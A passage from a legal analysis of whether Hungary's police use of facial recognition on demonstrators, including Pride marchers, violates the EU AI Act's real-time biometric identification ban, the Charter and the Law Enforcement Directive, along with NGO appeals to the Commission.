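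In 2021, TASZ called for a precise legal framework for facial recognition, drawn up openly and with civil society organisations involved, rather than a ban. It accepted that the technology might have benefits for law enforcement and national security. Its position was more moderate than in 2015, when it objected to the whole registry.

The registry's history suggests that a detailed law would not be enough. The FRT Act specifies who may request a search, for what purposes, and how long templates remain on file. Yet ten years after parliament passed the Act, TASZ could not find out what software the state was using or how often it was wrong.

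## Whether the police use of face matching breaks EU law

TASZ argues that using automatic comparison on people at a demonstration is a kind of surveillance that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) bans. It made this argument in a 2025 legal analysis with EDRi, ECNL and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties). The four groups also rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how the police handle personal data. No court is known to have ruled on either argument.

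The ban is in Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 February 2025, about ten weeks before Hungary extended face matching to every petty offence. It prohibits "the use of 'real-time' remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces" for law enforcement. National law may allow three exceptions:

- searching for missing people or for specific victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking
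- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying the suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

The ban applies only if the police are carrying out remote biometric identification in a public place, in real time and for law enforcement, and no exception covers what they do. The groups argue that the police use of face matching meets all four conditions.

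### Remote identification in a public place

The groups treat this condition as indisputable in the first version of the analysis, EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition of real-time remote biometric identification*. They are probably right about footage of a march, because a marcher filmed from a police van takes no active part in the identification, and the software compares her face with the whole registry.

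The Hungarian system analyses single still images, but this does not take it outside the AI Act. The Act's definition does not require video, and recital 17 in its preamble mentions pictures as well as footage. The use of still images matters more to whether the identification happens in real time, because an officer has to choose a frame and send it.

The ban probably does not cover automatic comparison during identity checks. If an officer stops someone who has no papers and photographs her at close range, she knows about the check and takes part in it.

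### What counts as real-time

Under Article 3(42), identification is real-time if capturing the biometric data, comparing it and identifying the person "all occur without a significant delay". The definition includes short delays so that the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly. Recital 17 adds "near-live" material. The European Commission's guidelines call for assessing each case separately, but treat a delay as significant "at least when the person is likely to have left the place" where the system captured the data.

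The groups reason that officers can use their direct connection to the matching system on the spot. Section 12/A of the FRT Act does not require them to wait until the demonstration is over.

Suppose the police film a marcher at 3 p.m. and send a still image five minutes later. By 3.10 an officer has picked her out from the photographs of the five matches, while she is still in the crowd. This would almost certainly count as real-time identification. It would also discourage people from exercising their freedom of assembly, an effect recital 32 warns about.

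However, the police may not be able to work this fast, because they must first request the photographs of the five matches from the source databases. The example holds if this takes seconds, but not if it takes a day, because the marcher will have gone home. The first version of the analysis lists this request as a step. The later version, *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, leaves it out and says the police can identify protesters "within moments". Outsiders cannot check this because the authorities refused to tell TASZ how fast the system is.

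The meaning of "the place" is also unclear when a crowd is moving. Ten minutes after the police film her, a marcher may be several streets away but still at the same event. If the place is the street corner where the camera stood, many identifications at a march would fall outside the ban. If it is the whole march, an identification made an hour or more after filming could still count as real-time. The second reading fits recital 32 better, because the surveillance would deter people from the event as a whole.

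The police must also open a formal procedure before they use face matching, which might cause a significant delay. Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee reply that the law does not specify how a procedure must begin. This step would make little difference if it took two minutes, but it might matter if officers had to complete it at the station. It is not publicly known how long it takes in practice.

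If the police store the footage and search for the marcher's face a week later, the delay is significant because she has long since left, so Article 5(1)(h) does not apply. The groups accept this distinction. In their May 2025 summary, published by EDRi, they describe retrospective identification as "high-risk", a category that the AI Act regulates but does not ban.

The main weakness of the argument is that the marcher would get the same fine a week later, and the police could punish everyone they recognise from a banned march without identifying anyone in real time.

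### A banned use and a permissive law

Article 5 bans a particular use of the technology, but the analysis mostly shows what Hungarian law permits, not that the police have searched the registry during a march. The groups anticipated this objection in the first version, arguing that section 12/A does not rule out real-time searches and so allows the state to develop them, whatever the current system can do.

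EU case law gives this some support. In a 1974 case about French rules for merchant seamen, the EU Court of Justice held that a state can breach EU law by keeping an incompatible law in force, even if the authorities do not apply it. But the French rules openly contradicted EU law, while section 12/A does not specify when a search may be run. A Hungarian court could read it together with the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, and conclude that it allows only later searches. A search during a march would then be illegal, but section 12/A itself could remain in force.

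The groups became more confident between the two versions without citing new evidence about the system. In the first, they concluded that the law permits uses that "should be considered" real-time. In the later one, they say that what section 12/A enables "clearly falls" under the definition, although they still say only that the police have a direct connection to the best of their knowledge. By 2026 ECNL was more cautious again, writing that the law "likely violates" the AI Act.

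The later version also misstates the Commission's guideline. Under the guideline, a delay is significant "at least" when the person has probably left, so a delay may also be significant while the person is still there. The groups wrongly conclude that identification is real-time unless the person has probably left.

### Petty offences as law enforcement

The AI Act defines law enforcement mainly in terms of criminal offences. Hungarian law treats attending a banned march as a petty offence, so the government could argue that the Act's ban does not apply.

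The groups respond by citing the Court of Justice's judgment in case C-439/19, which concerned penalty points for traffic offences in Latvia. Latvian law classed these offences as administrative, but the Court treated them as criminal under data protection law. It considered an offence's classification in national law, its nature and the severity of the penalty. The European Court of Human Rights uses the same criteria and, as the groups point out, has treated minor offences connected with assemblies as criminal. The fine for joining a banned march is meant to punish and deter, so that offence would probably count as criminal too.

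In the later version, the groups overstate their case by saying that all three criteria are met, because Hungarian law does not classify petty offences as crimes. They rely on the Hungarian Information Act, which includes petty offence procedures in its definition of data processing for law enforcement. But that definition lists criminal and petty offence proceedings separately, and only puts them under the same data protection rules. The error does little to weaken the argument, because an offence can count as criminal by its nature or its penalty alone.

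The groups add that if the police search footage for the organisers, whose offence is a crime, they also capture the faces of ordinary marchers. Exempting petty offences would make the ban easy to evade and give the weakest protection to people suspected of the least serious offences. The Court of Justice did not interpret the AI Act in C-439/19, so a court could still decide otherwise, but this part of the argument is fairly strong.

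### Why the exceptions do not apply

The last condition is the easiest to establish. Attending a peaceful march does not threaten anyone's life, and the penalty is only a fine. Even organising a banned assembly carries at most one year in prison, below the four-year threshold. Child protection in general is not an exception either, although the police could invoke one to search for a particular missing child.

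According to heise online's *Pride parades*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, argued that Hungary would violate the Act even if it invoked national security or presented Pride as a terrorist threat. Her point about national security is less certain, because the Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for national security. But Hungary could hardly claim that exemption for a system that the police use to fine people for petty offences.

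### The rules for later identification

Searching stored footage will eventually come under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 26(10) of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires the police to get approval for such a search, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an authority whose decisions a court can review. Each search must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific criminal offence. The police may not run untargeted searches without any link to an offence, or base a decision that harms someone on the software's output alone.

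These rules may help Hungarian marchers less than they seem to. The police do not need approval to initially identify a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They could argue that footage of an unknown person at a banned march meets this test.

Article 14(5) would change more, because it requires at least two competent, trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Hungary already does this for expert comparison but not for automatic comparison. However, national law may waive the requirement for law enforcement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

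None of these rules applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the list includes systems for law enforcement. If Budapest Pride takes place in June 2027, the police could search footage of it for months before the rules apply.

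The wait could be even longer for a system as old as Hungary's. The 2024 text of the AI Act gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems that were already in use, unless the design of those systems changes significantly before then. That deadline may apply to automatic comparison if the amendment left it in place.

### The Charter and the Law Enforcement Directive

The marcher identified after a week has a better case under the Charter and the Law Enforcement Directive, because neither depends on how fast the police act. In the first version, the groups said the Hungarian law violated both, but they made a detailed argument only about the AI Act. The later version, which cites a court opinion of 5 June 2025 and so dates from that day or later, gives the Charter about as much space as the AI Act.

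Article 10 of the Directive allows the police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The groups cite guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities. According to the guidelines, processing biometric data is always a serious interference with people's rights, and strict necessity rules out general or systematic processing. Face matching for every petty offence seems unlikely to meet this standard.

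The guidelines also call some police uses of facial recognition disproportionate, such as cameras that check everyone who walks past. This example only partly fits Hungary, because officers there choose which images to send. The difference would shrink if they sent a still image of every marcher.

The most useful precedent is *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided by the Strasbourg court in 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found images of this online, identified him and arrested him about a week later. A Russian court fined him for a minor offence. The Strasbourg court held that using facial recognition against him violated his right to private life.

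Glukhin's case closely resembles that of a marcher whom the police identify from stored footage. It could also help someone who cannot find out how the police recognised her. Glukhin had no direct proof that the police had used facial recognition, but the court inferred it from the circumstances, including how quickly they identified him.

The groups read the judgment too broadly, as if it covered the use of facial recognition against peaceful protesters or to enforce minor offences in general. *Hungary's Pride ban* (De Groot, 2025), a research briefing for the European Parliament, makes clear that Glukhin's case involved both a peaceful protester and a minor offence. The judgment gives little direct help to someone identified for littering, who would have to rely on strict necessity instead.

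Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a restriction on a right must also pursue a legitimate aim. The groups argue that the assembly ban has none. They cite the June 2025 opinion of an Advocate General, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who found no legitimate interest behind the 2021 law on which the ban rests. The Court's ruling against that law in April 2026 strengthens their position. According to HVG's *Ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergely ellen a Pride megszervezése miatt* (2026), the prosecutors who charged the mayor of Budapest concluded after the ruling that organising the march was no longer a crime. The argument about the ban's aim helps only people at LGBTQ events, however.

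The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. It applies when the police process biometric data to investigate a criminal offence, because they must then follow the Law Enforcement Directive. Hungary could object that the matter is purely internal, which is how the Kúria treated a Pride ban case in May 2025, according to De Groot. However, that case concerned the ban itself rather than the processing of biometric data.

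Hungary might escape the Directive and the AI Act's ban by arguing that petty offences are not criminal, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also EU law, would then apply. A Commission spokesperson told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that using facial recognition during or after a Pride event would be illegal under the GDPR.

The case under the Charter and the Directive is stronger than the one under the AI Act because it covers both a search during the march and one a week later, and does not depend on technical data that the authorities refuse to release.

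### The appeals to the European Commission

The Commission's first public response, in March 2025, left open whether the police use of facial recognition would break the AI Act. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said this depended on whether the police used it live or afterwards, while data protection rules applied in both cases, according to heise online. De Groot's report that the Commission condemned the law as violating the AI Act goes further than Regnier's conditional statement. *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* (Zsiros, 2025) reports that Brando Benifei, who monitors the AI Act for the European Parliament, called the plan a breach.

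Civil society groups appealed to the Commission at least three times that year. EDRi's *Civil society to European Commission* (2025) records the first appeal, which a broad coalition made in April. EDRi's *The European Commission must act now to defend fundamental rights in Hungary* (2025) describes another appeal, which EDRi and 46 other organisations sent in June, days before Budapest Pride. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called on Hungary to let the march go ahead without penalising organisers or participants.

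In July, the Dutch government also urged the European Commission to act and mentioned facial recognition in its letter. The Commission replied on 12 August that it was analysing the amendments and had asked Hungary to clarify several provisions. The reply mentioned neither facial recognition nor the AI Act.

On 29 September, five days before Pécs Pride, TASZ and its three partners made a more specific request in *Civil Society Calls on Commission to Act* (2025). They asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure, which can end with the Commission taking a member state to the Court of Justice. They also asked it to seek interim measures from the Court to stop Hungary from using the new laws before a judgment. They argued that Pécs Pride was a better test than Budapest Pride because it was legally an assembly rather than a city event, and so came fully under the new rules.

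In EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025), published after the Pécs march, ECNL's Karolina Iwańska criticised the EU's "silence". As of early December 2026, no infringement procedure over face matching is publicly known. ECNL wrote in 2026 that Hungary's use of the technology remained unchallenged and that it would support possible litigation if the law stayed in force.

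The Commission's AI Office, which the groups had also approached, probably has little power over the Hungarian police. Under the 2026 regulation, it supervises general-purpose AI models, some systems built on them, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other users of AI. The Commission could still take Hungary to court, but since the change of government it may prefer to wait to see whether parliament repeals the 2025 rules.

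### The petition for a full ban

In June 2025, TASZ helped launch a petition for a complete ban on face recognition in public spaces. The other initiators included EDRi, ECNL and Liberties, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025). The petition called on the Commission to investigate and punish Hungary's breach of EU law, and on every member state to adopt a national ban without exceptions. AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* reports that the petition collected 51,799 signatures and that the organisers submitted it to the German parliament. The German parliament could ban the technology in Germany but has no power over the Hungarian police.

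A full ban could close the gap that lets the police search footage a week after a march. But the petition does not say whether a ban in "public spaces" would cover a search that officers run at a police station using images from the street. It also does not explain why the police should not be allowed to use face recognition to find an abducted child, which the AI Act permits under strict conditions.

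The demand goes well beyond the legal framework TASZ called for in 2021 and the limits on automatic comparison it proposed in June 2026.
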